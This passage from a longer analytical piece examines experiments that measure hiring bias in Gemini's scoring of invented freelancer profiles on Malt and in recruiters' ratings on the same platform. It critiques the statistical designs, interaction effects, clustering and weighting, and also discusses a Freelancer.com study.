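| Size of past employer | Large or small | 2 |
| Industry of past employer | Banking and insurance, or online retail | 2 |

The researchers report 10,800 profiles. They paired each with 16 project briefs (the descriptions clients post), which covered every combination of the recruiter's gender, the company's size, whether it allowed remote work, and whether the job was full time. The other terms stayed the same: six months, €400 a day, JavaScript or TypeScript with Node.js, and five years of experience.

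For each of 172,800 pairs of freelancer profile and brief, the researchers asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that Malt already used, for the probability of hiring on a scale from 0 to 10, so one point stands for 10 percentage points. They asked three times per pair, which gave 518,400 scores, and averaged the three answers. The answers differed between runs for only 2.48% of pairs. The prompt was in French and contained no warning against bias, because the researchers wanted to see the model's default behaviour.

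### Why crossing turns a coefficient into a difference of means

An invented example with two attributes shows what crossing achieves. Suppose a model gives these scores to four freelancers.

| | Man | Woman | Woman minus man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough experience | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Too little experience | 6.0 | 5.6 | −0.4 |
| Average | 7.0 | 6.8 | −0.2 |

Suppose 90% of the men on the real platform have enough experience but only 50% of the women do. The men's average score is then 0.9 × 8.0 + 0.1 × 6.0 = 7.8, and the women's is 0.5 × 8.0 + 0.5 × 5.6 = 6.8. A regression on gender alone would give a coefficient of −1.0 for women, mostly because fewer of them have enough experience.

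In the crossed table, half the men and half the women have enough experience, so the gap of −0.2 between their averages cannot come from a difference in experience. The omitted-variable formula gives zero distortion because the groups do not differ in experience. A regression gives −0.2 for gender whether or not it includes experience. The same holds with ten attributes, and overlap is complete because each woman has a male counterpart with the same other attributes.

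*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) gives the general definition of this quantity, the average marginal component effect. It is the average change in the outcome when one attribute changes and the others stay fixed, averaged over the distribution of the others. In the example, the researcher set that distribution to half experienced and half inexperienced.

The averaging affects how to read the coefficients. Let F be 1 for a woman and L be 1 for too little experience. Two regressions describe the table:

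score = 8.1 − 0.2 × F − 2.2 × L

score = 8.0 + 0 × F − 2.0 × L − 0.4 × F × L

The coefficient on F is −0.2 without the product term and 0 with it, and both are correct because they measure different effects. The −0.2 is the average effect of a woman's name over both levels of experience. The 0 is the effect for an experienced freelancer, and the interaction coefficient of −0.4 is the extra penalty for a woman who lacks experience.

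### The two equations

For profile i and brief j, the main equation is

score(i, j) = α + Σ βₖ xₖ(i) + Σ δₙ mₙ(i, j) + ε(i, j)

The x terms are features of the profile alone, such as a female name or a bachelor's degree. The m terms describe how the profile fits the brief, such as fewer years of experience than the client wants. β and δ are the weights, and ε is what the equation does not explain. Each attribute has a reference value, and the reference profile is that of a European man with a master's degree who matches the brief in all respects.

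The equation for interactions adds an indicator G, which is 1 for members of the group under study, such as freelancers with female names:

score(i, j) = α + θ G(i) + Σ βₖ xₖ(i) + Σ δₙ mₙ(i, j) + Σ φₖ xₖ(i) G(i) + Σ λₙ mₙ(i, j) G(i) + ε(i, j)

Here θ is the group's advantage or disadvantage when everything else is at its reference value. The φ and λ terms show how much more or less each feature counts for the group. If λ for missing experience is −0.4, missing experience lowers a group member's score by 0.4 points more than anyone else's.

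In a balanced design, the weights in the main equation are averages over all the profiles, like the −0.2 in the example, although Hoffmann and colleagues describe them as changes from the reference profile. Only θ applies to the reference profile itself.

### What raised and lowered the scores

The table gives the largest effect of each attribute, mostly from the version that Hoffmann and colleagues first presented at a workshop in September 2025.

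| Feature of the freelancer | Effect on the score (points out of 10) |
|---|---|
| Less experience than the client wants | −2.25 |
| No record on the platform | −1.19 |
| Distant skills | −0.69 |
| Daily rate that differs from the client's | up to −0.52 |
| Prefers remote work when the job is on site | −0.50 |
| Part-time preference | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Bachelor's instead of master's degree | −0.06 |
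| Past employer of another size or industry | −0.04 to −0.05 |
| European female name | +0.002 (not significant) |
| Arabic male name | +0.001 (not significant) |

A woman's name raised the estimated probability of hiring by 0.02 percentage points, while too little experience lowered it by 22.5 points. Having close substitutes for the required skills, rather than the skills themselves, lowered it by 0.3 points. One completed project halved the penalty for having no record.

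The order of the list depends partly on the values the researchers chose. The inexperienced freelancers had one year of experience when the client wanted five. If the researchers had given them four years, the penalty would probably have been much smaller.

The main equation accounts for 90% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.90), and the researchers conclude that the model behaves almost as if it added up weights. Experience alone accounts for about 70% of the variation. A third of the profiles had one year of experience, a third had five and a third had nine, with effects of −2.25, 0 and +0.07. The variance of those three effects is 1.16, compared with 1.3² = 1.69 for all the scores. The unexplained 10% corresponds to a typical error of about 0.4 points, many times larger than the effect of any name, so a high R² does not rule out unequal treatment in individual cases.

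The model also gave lower scores to freelancers who charged less than the client offered. A rate €100 below the budget lowered the score by about half a point. In one justification, the model wrote that the "rate is below the offer, which may indicate limited experience". Such justifications are weak evidence about the cause of a score. The model had to give the score before the justification, and language models write text in order, so the justification could not have influenced the score.

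Putting the explanation first might have changed the results. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 4,100 résumés that contained no names but mentioned languages, hobbies and volunteering typical of different groups in Singapore. Compared with asking for a verdict alone, asking for a short explanation first did not consistently make the models fairer and could widen the gaps between groups.

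### Interactions of a few hundredths of a point

The averages for names are close to zero, but in the interaction equation, other features counted slightly differently for each group. The model penalized women more than men for having worked in another industry or charging too little, and less for charging too much, lacking experience or having only a bachelor's degree.

A man with an Arabic name who matched the brief perfectly scored 0.026 points lower than an otherwise identical man with a European name. Too little experience lowered the Arabic man's score by 0.071 points less than the European man's, so he scored 0.045 points higher when both were inexperienced. When both instead had no record on the platform, the original gap widened by 0.068 points, leaving him 0.094 behind.

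Averaging these differences over the balanced design almost cancels them. Each of the three levels of experience and skills covers a third of the profiles, each of the five rates and records covers a fifth, each degree covers half, and on-site jobs meet freelancers who prefer remote work in a quarter of the pairs. The figures that the researchers quote give

−0.026 + (0.071 + 0.019) × 1/3 + 0.029 × 1/4 + (0.033 − 0.039 − 0.068) × 1/5 − 0.011 × 1/2 = −0.009

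The other interactions account for the remaining hundredth of a point between this and the published average of +0.001.

*Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) warns that such an average does not prove that an attribute doesn't matter. A narrow margin of error around zero shows only that the average effect is weak. If the model raised the scores of 5% of women by one point and lowered those of 4.8% by one point, the average would be +0.002, yet nearly one woman in ten would have received a different score because of her name. The design makes it possible to check for this, since each woman's profile is paired with an otherwise identical man's profile scored against the same brief, but Hoffmann and colleagues do not report how often the paired scores differed.

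They nevertheless conclude that the model applies "fundamentally different evaluation criteria" to different groups. This is too strong for effects of this size. An interaction of 0.071 changes the penalty for inexperience from 2.25 points to 2.18. They also write that weaker signals, such as a lower reputation or a partial skill match, hurt minority candidates more. Their figures for Arabic names support this for reputation, but mismatched skills lower Arabic men's scores less than Europeans' scores.

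Female and Arabic names received slightly lower scores when the brief was for a remote contract. The researchers attribute this to uncertainty and prejudice at a distance, but the scores show only that the gap changed, not why.

A striking gap between groups can be almost entirely the sum of each attribute's separate effect, with hardly any interaction between attributes. In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026), 18 models rated 32 invented applicants from 0 to 100. The applicants covered every combination of gender, race, age, citizenship and education, and each model rated each applicant ten times for a loan, ten for a job and ten for a flat, giving 17,280 ratings. For the job, Black women with degrees scored 3.66 points more than white men without them. The average effects were +0.37 for women, +1.14 for Black applicants and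 +2.13 for degree holders, which add up to 3.64. The sum was 3.01 for loans, where the actual gap was 2.94, and 3.56 for flats, where the actual gap was also 3.56.

White men without degrees therefore came last because the models gave a little less for each of the three characteristics, not because of the combination itself. The averages for race, gender and education together predict the group's position almost exactly, although Chupilkin is right that looking at race or gender alone can hide it. Ratings in the hiring test averaged 94.68, close to the top of the scale, which left little room for differences at the upper end.

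### Checking the analysis

The attributes listed for the Malt experiment do not match the stated number of profiles. Multiplying the numbers of values gives

3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 21,600

This is exactly twice the 10,800 that Hoffmann and colleagues report, and both published versions contain the same discrepancy. The 10,800 total is consistent with the paper's 172,800 pairs, which equal 10,800 × 16. Either the list of values contains a mistake or the experiment left out half of the combinations. The researchers report a separate effect for each of the five attributes with two values, so no two of those can have been perfectly correlated. If combinations were left out, the gender estimate would be unaffected as long as the remaining profiles had the same mix of other attributes for each name, but the paper does not identify those profiles.

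The significance tests have a different weakness. The researchers clustered their standard errors by brief because scores for the same brief are related. Since each brief was paired with every profile, this amounts to calculating the gender gap separately for each brief and measuring how much the 16 gaps differ. The usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors assumes many clusters. With 16, the appropriate threshold is about 2.13, so an interaction 2.0 standard errors from zero would be significant under the usual threshold but not the appropriate one. The researchers do not report which threshold they used.

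The study also tested roughly 17 interactions for each of three groups (women, Arabic men and holders of bachelor's degrees). With about 50 tests at the 5% level, two or three would look significant by chance even if the model treated all groups alike. An effect of a few hundredths of a point could easily be one of these chance results.

All 16 briefs describe the same six-month web project at the same price, so the margin of error reflects only how the gap varies between versions of one job. More briefs of the same kind would not help much. Chupilkin clustered by model, which measures how the gap varies between models, and repeated the analysis with the stricter threshold for 18 clusters. Neither approach measures how the results would vary with a different prompt.

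The sample profile shows that the experiment changed the job title as well as the name. The profile belongs to "Marie", and its headline is "Full Stack Developer (female)", probably because French has masculine and feminine forms of the title. The second signal of gender makes it harder to argue that the effect was small because the model missed the name. But the +0.002 is the combined effect of the name and the title, and it may not hold in English, where "developer" doesn't indicate gender. If the researchers used only one name for each of the three groups, the estimates also mix the effect of gender or origin with the effect of that particular name, as in the previous section.

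### Women who write content

The researchers repeated the experiment for freelancers who write text designed to rank well in search engines, to see whether the results held in another occupation. Most of these freelancers have female names. The skills were search-optimised writing, editorial writing and proofreading. The main industry was online retail instead of banking, and the alternative was tourism.

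The main equation again explained most of the variation (R² = 0.865), and skills mattered much more than they did for developers. The model significantly lowered women's scores on average and slightly raised those of Arabic men. The researchers describe the gender bias as slight. It contradicts the simple stereotype explanation that the model favours whichever gender is more common in the occupation.

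Each test held occupation constant, so the experiment could not measure how gender and occupation interact in general. The two tests differ in skills, industries and profile wording as well as in their usual gender mix, and any of these could explain why a woman's name mattered for writers but not for developers. Testing 20 occupations, half with mostly male and half with mostly female freelancers, would better show whether the gender mix matters. The result for writers shows that auditing a model on one occupation is not enough to clear it for all of them.

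### Scoring one profile or ranking three

A client who needs one developer has to choose between candidates, so the researchers asked the model to rank random groups of three profiles. Skills became by far the most important attribute, while experience and reputation counted for less. Names and education made up a larger share of the total weight than in the scoring test.

Ranking can give small signals more influence than scoring does. Suppose a model gives a man and a woman with the same qualifications 7 out of 10 each. A ranking still has to put one of them first, and the model could choose the man every time.

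The Malt results are too limited to show that this happened. The researchers report each weight as a share of the sum of all the weights, ignoring plus and minus signs. Suppose the only weights are 2.25 for experience and 0.05 for a name. The name's share is 2.2%. If the weight on experience fell to 0.95, the name's share would rise to 5%, even though its effect was the same. Without the signs, the shares also do not show whether women moved up or down. The ranking prompt in the paper is identical to the scoring prompt, which asks for a score for one profile, so it is unclear what instructions the model received.

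*Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) shows how the rules of a comparison can create an apparent bias. Chen and Xiao wrote 620 versions of 20 Australian résumés that differed only in a section on activities and interests, and gave pairs of them to nine models. When the models had to pick a winner, they mostly picked the résumé that came first, and one group appeared to be selected at as little as 0.39 times the rate of Anglo applicants, far below the four-fifths threshold. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94% of the time and the gap disappeared. In a separate scoring test, any common difference between minority and Anglo applicants was below 0.13 points out of 100.

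They call the 0.39 spurious, which is right if the aim is to measure how the models rate different groups. But an employer who makes a model choose would still get those choices.

Scoring does not always avoid the problem. Tan and colleagues had models compare résumés, with ties allowed, and score each résumé separately. They found gaps between groups under both methods, and résumés with markers of Chinese and Caucasian men had an advantage. One of their measures was how often a group's résumés shared the top score for a job. A résumé that scores 91 when the best score is 92 does not count toward this measure, so a one-point difference can matter as much as a twenty-point one.

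### The cost of a balanced market

Hoffmann and colleagues excluded some impossible combinations of attributes. A freelancer without projects cannot have ratings or a badge, so they combined these three signals into five possible records. They also left out Arabic women, who are extremely rare among the platform's developers. The experiment therefore compares women and men only among Europeans and cannot show how gender and origin interact. This limitation matters because, on TaskRabbit, Black women's position in search results could not have been predicted from the positions of white women and Black men.

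The combinations still included unlikely freelancers, and a beginner with five projects, a badge and a rate of €500 counted as much as an experienced developer with an ordinary rate.

Crossing also removes gender's effects on scores through other attributes. Suppose 30% of the women on the platform and 10% of the men ask for €100 less than the client offers. The half-point penalty for doing so would lower women's average score by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 points compared with men's, about 50 times the size of the average effect of a female name, and in the opposite direction. The model hardly used the name in the experiment, but whether it would give real women lower scores also depends on what they charge, their experience and how many projects they have completed.

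Researchers can correct for unrealistic proportions, though not for missing indirect effects, by weighting the profiles according to how common they are:

effect in the market = sum over profiles of (market share of the profile × effect for that profile)

In the invented table, a woman's name lowers the score by 0.4 points when the freelancer lacks enough experience and has no effect otherwise. A balanced design weights the two experience levels equally, so the average effect is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.2. If 90% of the market has enough experience, weighting by market share gives 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−0.4) = −0.04. This weighting does not bring the confounding back, because a profile with a man's name gets the same weight as the otherwise identical profile with a woman's name.

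As with the direct effect in the first section, the result depends on whose profiles are used as weights. It is −0.04 with the men's profiles and −0.2 with the women's, half of which show enough experience. The second figure is the average effect on the women actually on the platform.

The same method can change the sign of the Malt result for Arabic names. Suppose 10% of developers have too little experience, 60% have no record on the platform, and everything else matches the brief. The effect is then −0.026 + 0.10 × 0.071 − 0.60 × 0.068 = −0.06 points, compared with +0.001 in the balanced design. This is still only 0.6 percentage points in the estimated probability of hiring, because a weighted average cannot be larger than the largest effect for any single profile.

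Weighting makes a bigger difference when the interactions are larger. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, reanalysed an experiment in which 1,583 Americans chose between invented political candidates. Each candidate had 13 attributes, whose values were chosen at random with equal probability. Being a woman lowered support for congressional candidates by 0.09 percentage points, which is practically nothing. But two-thirds of the Republican candidates in the experiment were neutral on abortion or supported abortion rights, compared with only 3 of 296 real Republican legislators.

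In a simulation of the experiment with the attributes of real members of Congress, women gained 5.69 points with the profiles of Democrats and lost 1.98 with those of Republicans. The near-zero average had come from candidates who hardly resembled either party. For presidential candidates, gender interacted little with the other attributes, and the realistic profiles gave about the same result as the balanced ones. The estimate changes only if the effect varies between profiles and the mix of profiles in the market differs from that in the experiment.

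Weighting after the experiment costs precision, because a few profiles then count for much more than the rest. De la Cuesta and colleagues measure the loss with the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

If half the profiles are experienced and the target share is 90%, experienced profiles get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and the rest get 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The effective sample is then 1/(0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2²) = 61% of the original. With ten independent attributes, each this far from its market share, it falls to 0.61¹⁰, or about 0.7%, which would reduce the 172,800 pairs to an effective sample of about 1,200.

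### Random draws and fractional designs

Full crossing quickly requires a large number of profiles, because each new attribute multiplies the total. If the Malt researchers had used 19 names per group, as Kline and colleagues did in their experiment on American employers, they would have needed 205,200 profiles and 3.3 million pairs.

Researchers can avoid scoring every combination by assigning each attribute's value at random and creating only as many profiles as the budget allows. Gao and colleagues drew names this way from long lists, within matched pairs of candidates. Adding names or attributes does not require more profiles, though each value then appears less often.

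The drawback is that the attributes are no longer perfectly uncorrelated. With 10,800 random profiles, the correlation between gender and experience would typically be about 0.01. Because experience has such a large effect, even this small correlation could shift the difference between men's and women's average scores by about 0.02 points, ten times the effect of a female name in the Malt study. Either including experience in a regression or using matched twins removes the shift.

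A fractional design is a compromise that keeps a carefully chosen part of the full set. Suppose a model starts at 8 points, takes off 2 for too little experience and 1 for having no record, and takes off another 0.4 when both are missing. It ignores gender. Crossing three attributes with two values each gives eight profiles, but a researcher could use just these four:

| Gender | Experience | Record on the platform | Score |
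|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | Enough | Yes | 8.0 |
| Woman | Too little | None | 4.6 |
| Man | Enough | None | 7.0 |
| Man | Too little | Yes | 6.0 |

Half the women and half the men have enough experience, and half of each have a record, so gender is uncorrelated with both. Yet the women average 6.3 and the men 6.5, because the only profile with neither experience nor a record, which loses an extra 0.4 points, belongs to a woman. With all eight profiles, both averages are 6.4. In statistical terms, the effect of gender is aliased with the interaction between experience and record, which means the two can't be separated using these data. With ten attributes, a researcher can usually choose the fraction so that gender is aliased only with interactions among many attributes, which tend to be small. If the Malt experiment did leave out half of the combinations, the harm depends on which half it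 left out.

For researchers who care about one attribute, De la Cuesta and colleagues propose a design that is both realistic and precise. To study gender, for example, it assigns gender by a coin toss and draws all the other attributes in the proportions found in the real population. For all the candidates in the political experiment, with Republican profiles, a simulation of this design put the effect of being a woman between −3.30 and −1.10 points. Adjusting the original balanced experiment afterwards gave a much wider range, −6.39 to +0.63.

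Malt is well placed to run such an experiment because it has its freelancers' profiles. It could take a random sample, create a male and a female version of each profile, and have the model score both. This would preserve the real correlations among experience, price and reputation while removing their correlation with gender. But the researchers could no longer cleanly estimate how much each of these attributes affects the score, because the attributes would again be correlated.

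## Recruiters rating invented profiles on the same platform

Hoffmann and colleagues proposed showing recruiters the invented profiles that Gemini had scored. *(Mis)Perceptions of the Labor Market* (Deschamps, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with new profiles on one of Europe's largest freelance platforms. The paper does not name the platform, but one of its authors works for Malt and two took part in the language-model study, so it is almost certainly the same marketplace. Clients there find most freelancers by searching and reading profiles themselves, so recruiters' judgments matter more than a model's.

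### The recruiters and the profiles

In late 2025 the platform emailed recruiters who had recently contacted a freelancer. The analysis covers 348 of them, who each rated 25 invented profiles for a €50 voucher. They spent a median of 17 seconds per profile, and the researchers excluded anyone who averaged under ten seconds.

These recruiters had hired more often than the platform's average recruiter, and about 80% worked for firms with ten or fewer employees. The researchers could not invite the very largest companies, whose accounts the platform's staff handle directly. When they weighted the ratings to match the platform's recruiters on past hiring, years of membership and firm size, the estimates of interest in hiring barely changed. Weighting cannot correct for differences that the platform does not record, such as how carefully recruiters read profiles.

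Each recruiter chose one of nine job categories, which covered software and web development, marketing, writing, social media and translation. They then ticked the skills they needed, and every profile they saw had those skills. This made the task realistic, but it means the experiment cannot show how much a missing skill matters.

The researchers drew each attribute independently at random, with probabilities based on the platform's data for that job. About 70% of profiles had a master's degree, for example, and 30% had never completed a job on the platform. Women's names appeared on 20% of the developers' profiles, compared with a third in the factorial experiment with Gemini. Rare values therefore count for less in the average effects than they would in a design that uses every value equally often.

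The frequency of each attribute is realistic, but the combinations of attributes are not. Suppose 30% of freelancers have no completed jobs and 25% charge over €600 a day, but only 2% are in both groups. Drawing the two attributes independently would put 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% of profiles in both. Recruiters therefore sometimes saw beginners charging what experienced freelancers charge. Even the separate frequencies are approximate, because the researchers spread prices evenly across the usual range and raised the share of some groups so that women and people of Middle Eastern or North African (MENA) origin each made up at least 20% of the profiles in every category.

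Each profile had a first name and a blurred, computer-generated photo that matched the name. The researchers used the 20 most common names for each combination of gender and origin in each job category, so no result depends on a single name. They also included MENA women, who were not in the Gemini experiment.

### Why honest ratings pay

Recruiters who know that a profile is invented have little reason to think hard about it. Résumé experiments avoid this problem by deceiving employers, which also wastes the employers' time. In 2019 Kessler, Low and Sullivan introduced an alternative called incentivised résumé rating. Researchers tell recruiters that the profiles are invented, but that the ratings they give will determine which real candidates they hear about.

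Deschamps and colleagues promised each recruiter five real freelancers. They ran a separate ridge regression on each recruiter's ratings to estimate how much that person valued each attribute. Ridge regression pulls estimates towards zero, and they used it because 25 ratings alone are too few for reliable estimates. They then used the results to score real freelancers who met the recruiter's stated needs, and emailed the recruiter the top five.

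Suppose a recruiter's ratings imply that ten more years of experience raise a freelancer's score by 0.5 points and that charging €100 more a day lowers it by 0.3. A real freelancer who has ten more years of experience than a rival and charges €100 more a day would then score 0.2 points higher. If the recruiter had exaggerated her dislike of high prices, so that the extra €100 lowered the score by 0.6 points, the rival would score 0.1 points higher, and she would be sent the freelancer she wants less.

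The incentive is weaker for gender and origin, because the researchers left both out of the recommendations, so a recruiter who hid a preference for men lost nothing by it. The instructions did not mention the omission, so recruiters had no particular reason to treat names differently from the rest of the profile. They could still have wanted to look fair to the platform, which they knew would analyse their answers.

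### Interest in hiring and likelihood of acceptance

Recruiters answered two main questions about each profile, both on a scale from 1 to 10. They rated how much they would like to hire the person, assuming he or she would accept, and how likely the person was to accept.

A callback experiment cannot separate these two judgments, because an employer may ignore an applicant who seems too weak or one who seems too good to be interested in the job. Recruiters were about as interested in freelancers who had worked for well-known large companies as in other freelancers, but thought them less likely to accept. In a callback experiment, that doubt could have been mistaken for a low opinion of their work.

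The table gives the average effect of each attribute in points. An asterisk marks significance at the 5% level.

| Change in the profile | Interest in hiring | Likelihood of accepting |
|---|---|---|
| €100 more per day | −0.154* | −0.134* |
| At least one completed job on the platform | +0.232* | +0.097 |
| Reputation badge | +0.227* | +0.042 |
| Ten more years of experience | +0.313* | +0.006 |
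| Two past jobs described instead of one | +0.478* | +0.176* |
| Master's degree | +0.055 | −0.049 |
| Past work for well-known large companies | +0.075 | −0.126* |
| Woman's name and photo | +0.014 | +0.047 |
| MENA name and photo | −0.015 | −0.075 |

Recruiters cared about experience and a record on the platform, but hardly about degrees or famous employers. The largest effect in the table came from describing a second past job, although recruiters knew that the profiles showed only a selection. The extra detail probably made it easier to judge whether the person suited the project.

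### Gender and origin

The researchers found no evidence of gender discrimination. The margin of error around the +0.014 estimate runs from −0.09 to +0.12 points, so any average penalty for women was probably smaller than the effect of charging €60 more a day.

Profiles with MENA names received about the same interest as others, but recruiters rated them 0.075 points less likely to accept, a difference of 5% of a standard deviation that is significant only at the 10% level. With 13 attributes and two questions, two or three results would reach that level by chance even if no attribute mattered. Weighting the sample to match the platform barely changed the estimate but increased its margin of error, so the result was no longer significant even at the 10% level.

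The researchers attribute the effect entirely to recruiters who said that diversity mattered relatively little to them. The penalty was 0.145 points among those recruiters and 0.018 among the rest. The difference of 0.127 has a standard error of about 0.084, so it could easily be due to chance.

Average ratings could also miss discrimination at the top of the list, which matters because a client usually hires only one person. The researchers therefore checked which profiles received a recruiter's highest rating, counting ties, and 13.7% did. MENA names lowered the chance by 0.8 percentage points and women's names raised it by 0.6, but neither effect is distinguishable from zero. The margin of error for MENA names includes a drop of about 2.6 points, which would mean an impact ratio of roughly 0.8, so the experiment is too small to rule out a gap that American regulators would notice.

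A large French résumé experiment found about 30% fewer callbacks for applicants of MENA origin. Deschamps and colleagues suggest that employers discriminate less when they hire freelancers, because the jobs are short and the tasks well defined. Another possible reason for the difference is that recruiters who rate a profile don't commit to calling or hiring anyone.

People on the platform expected more discrimination than the ratings showed. The researchers paid a second group of recruiters and freelancers to predict the first group's ratings. On average, this second group predicted that MENA names would reduce hiring interest by 0.093 points, while the actual reduction was 0.015. In technical jobs, where predictions and ratings differed most, the predicted effect was 0.18 points lower than the actual one. The predictors may have been wrong about their colleagues, or they may have been thinking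 of real hiring, where they had seen or experienced worse treatment.

### One price, two meanings

The effect of price is smaller than it would be if recruiters saw price only as a cost. They also rated each person's competence, and an extra €100 a day raised that rating by 0.077 points. When the researchers added the competence rating to the regression on interest, the coefficient on price went from −0.154 to −0.215. The omitted-variable formula connects the two numbers, since each point of competence went with 0.795 points of interest:

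total effect of price = effect as a cost + effect through perceived competence

−0.154 = −0.215 + 0.795 × 0.077

Because prices were randomly assigned, the −0.154 is an effect of price, but it includes any conclusions recruiters drew from the price about competence, which makes perceived competence a mediator. The experiment measures this combined effect reliably, but splitting it between cost and competence requires assuming that no other factor influenced both ratings. Recruiters gave the two ratings within seconds of each other, so someone who liked a profile for another reason, such as a well-written job description, probably raised both. The 0.795 would then be too high, and the effect of price as a cost would be smaller than 0.215.

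The effect of price on recruiters' interest also depends on their budget. The researchers asked recruiters for the most they would pay for their next freelancer. Each extra €100 raised interest by 0.211 points below that limit and lowered it by 0.427 points above it. The average effect of −0.154 is therefore inaccurate for profiles on either side of the limit.

If price affected perceived competence differently for women than for men, equal prices would not mean equal treatment. The price effect was −0.150 for men's profiles and −0.192 for women's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

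The second group's predictions are relevant to why women ask for less, which Teutloff and colleagues could not settle with their records. Freelancers expected an extra €100 to reduce interest by only 0.020 points, far less than it did. Men underestimated the reduction by 0.143 points and women by 0.122, so their beliefs were nearly the same. This gives little support to the idea that women ask for less because they fear the penalty more than men do. However, the predictions concerned profiles in general, and a woman might still expect recruiters to react worse to a high price from her.

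### Recruiters and Gemini compared

The table compares the effects of several attributes that the two experiments share, in points and, in brackets, in standard deviations of each set of scores. The standard deviation is 1.97 for the recruiters' interest ratings and 1.3 for Gemini's scores.

| Change in the profile | Recruiters | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Four fewer years of experience | −0.13 (0.06) | −2.25 (1.73) |
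| No completed job instead of one | −0.23 (0.12) | −0.63 (0.48) |
| No reputation badge | −0.23 (0.12) | −0.31 (0.24) |
| Price €100 below the budget | −0.21 (0.11) | −0.48 (0.37) |
| Remote work only, for an on-site job | −0.35 (0.18) | −0.50 (0.38) |
| No master's degree | −0.06 (0.03) | −0.06 (0.05) |
| Woman's name | +0.01 (0.01) | +0.00 (0.00) |
| Arabic or MENA name | −0.02 (0.01) | +0.00 (0.00) |

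The recruiters' preferences mostly ran in the same direction as Gemini's. Both gave higher scores to people with a record on the platform, put little weight on degrees, and gave lower scores to people who charged less than the client was willing to pay. Hoffmann and colleagues had wondered whether it was reasonable for Gemini to penalize low rates, but the recruiters did so too. The figure for remote work is the least certain because only 51 recruiters needed someone on site.

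Experience is the main exception, with an effect more than 25 times larger for Gemini than for the recruiters in standard deviations. This is partly because Gemini's brief required at least five years of experience, which a freelancer with one year did not have. The recruiters were thinking of their own projects, many of which may not have needed an experienced person. The recruiters' figure also assumes that each year of experience between one and twenty counts equally.

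The two sets of scores also measure different things. Gemini gave a single probability of hiring, which Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge may include the freelancer's likelihood of accepting. The recruiters' interest ratings exclude that likelihood by design. The recruiters also covered nine kinds of work, while the Gemini figures are for full-stack developers only.

Converting points into standard deviations does not make the scales comparable, because the standard deviation depends on which profiles the researchers chose. Experience accounts for about 70% of the variance in Gemini's scores. If the researchers had given every invented developer enough experience, the standard deviation would have fallen from 1.3 to about 0.7, and every other bracketed Gemini effect would have nearly doubled with no change in the model's behavior.

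Deschamps and colleagues instead convert the recruiters' preferences into money. A first completed job is worth 0.232/0.215 × €100 = €108 a day, or more than €2,000 for a month of full-time work. This conversion fails for Gemini because its scores fell whether the price rose or fell, so there is no single price effect to divide by.

Women's names had near-zero effects on both the recruiters' and Gemini's ratings, but this is weak evidence that they agree because the recruiters' estimate is far less precise. Its standard error is 0.052 points, 26 times Gemini's effect of 0.002. Shrinking the margin of error to 0.002 would take about 900,000 recruiters. Hoffmann and colleagues' original proposal, to ask both the same question about the same profiles, would remove most of the other obstacles.

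### Crowd workers and Freelancer.com's records

Recruiters' ratings of profiles concern only the first stage of a freelance job, choosing the freelancer. In *Unmasking Hiring Bias*, Zheng and Shan (2025) studied that choice with an experiment and the rating afterwards with marketplace records.

The researchers collected profiles from Freelancer.com, a global marketplace, and had a language model write new ones based on them. The two profiles in a pair had the same rating, hourly price, completion rate and tagline, and similar descriptions. Their names suggested a man or a woman from India or the United States. People on Amazon Mechanical Turk, most of whom probably don't hire freelancers for a living, then chose which of the two they would hire.

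Of the 1,980 pairs, 993 matched a woman with a man from the same country, and participants chose the woman in 517 of them (52%). The margin of error is about three points, so this could be chance. Country mattered more, with participants choosing the American in 58% of the other pairs. Zheng and Shan also asked which person in a pair seemed more of a leader. They found no significant difference between the sexes within either country, but adding the two countries together gives 218 choices of the woman and 164 of the man, a gap that chance would rarely produce. However, each participant judged several pairs, so the true margins of error are wider than those calculated here.

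The records show the opposite pattern. Zheng and Shan inferred gender from profile photos with face-recognition software, and compared freelancers who had only five-star ratings with those who had at least one lower rating. Women had 51% higher odds of having a lower rating. Zheng and Shan describe this as women being 51% more likely to have one, but odds are not probabilities. In their model, the probability for Indian freelancers is about 42% for men and 52% for women, so women are about 24% more likely to have a lower rating.

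They conclude that bias against women may be mild when clients hire and more severe when clients judge the work. The regressions on the records include only gender and country, however, and leave out occupation, price, experience and the number of reviews. The number of reviews matters because of how they defined the outcome. Someone with 140 reviews has had more chances to receive a four than someone with 40. Their own models, with an interaction between gender and country, give these estimates:

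| Group | Average number of reviews | Share with a rating below five stars |
|---|---|---|
| Indian women | 140 | 53% |
| Indian men | 113 | 42% |
| American men | 55 | 34% |
| American women | 43 | 32% |

The groups with more reviews also have more imperfect records. Zheng and Shan call the disadvantage for women consistent across the two countries because the interaction was not significant, but the estimate for American women is slightly better than the one for American men.

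A rough calculation shows how much the number of reviews could explain. Suppose every review has the same small chance of falling below five stars, whoever did the work, and every freelancer has the average number of reviews for their group. A chance of 0.48% per review gives Indian men their 42%:

1 − (1 − 0.0048)¹¹³ = 0.42

With 140 reviews, the same chance gives Indian women 49%. This accounts for more than half of the gap between 42% and 53%, without any difference in the work or in how clients judged it. Review counts vary widely within each group, so the true contribution may be larger or smaller, but the regression should have included the number of reviews.

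### Why the two results do not form a sequence

The experiment measures the direct effect of a name on a choice between matched profiles. The records show a total difference between people whom software classified as men and women, including differences in occupation, price and number of jobs. The records can't be read as a continuation of the experiment, because that would require both to measure the effect of the same attribute on the same market.

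The people judging also differed, since Mechanical Turk workers chose between strangers with no money at stake, while the ratings came from clients who had paid for the work. As on Fiverr, only hired freelancers have ratings, and here that selection could make women look worse. If clients preferred women, as one experiment that Zheng and Shan cite suggests, they may have hired some weaker ones, which would lower women's ratings even if clients judged the work without bias. The records alone cannot show whether this happened.

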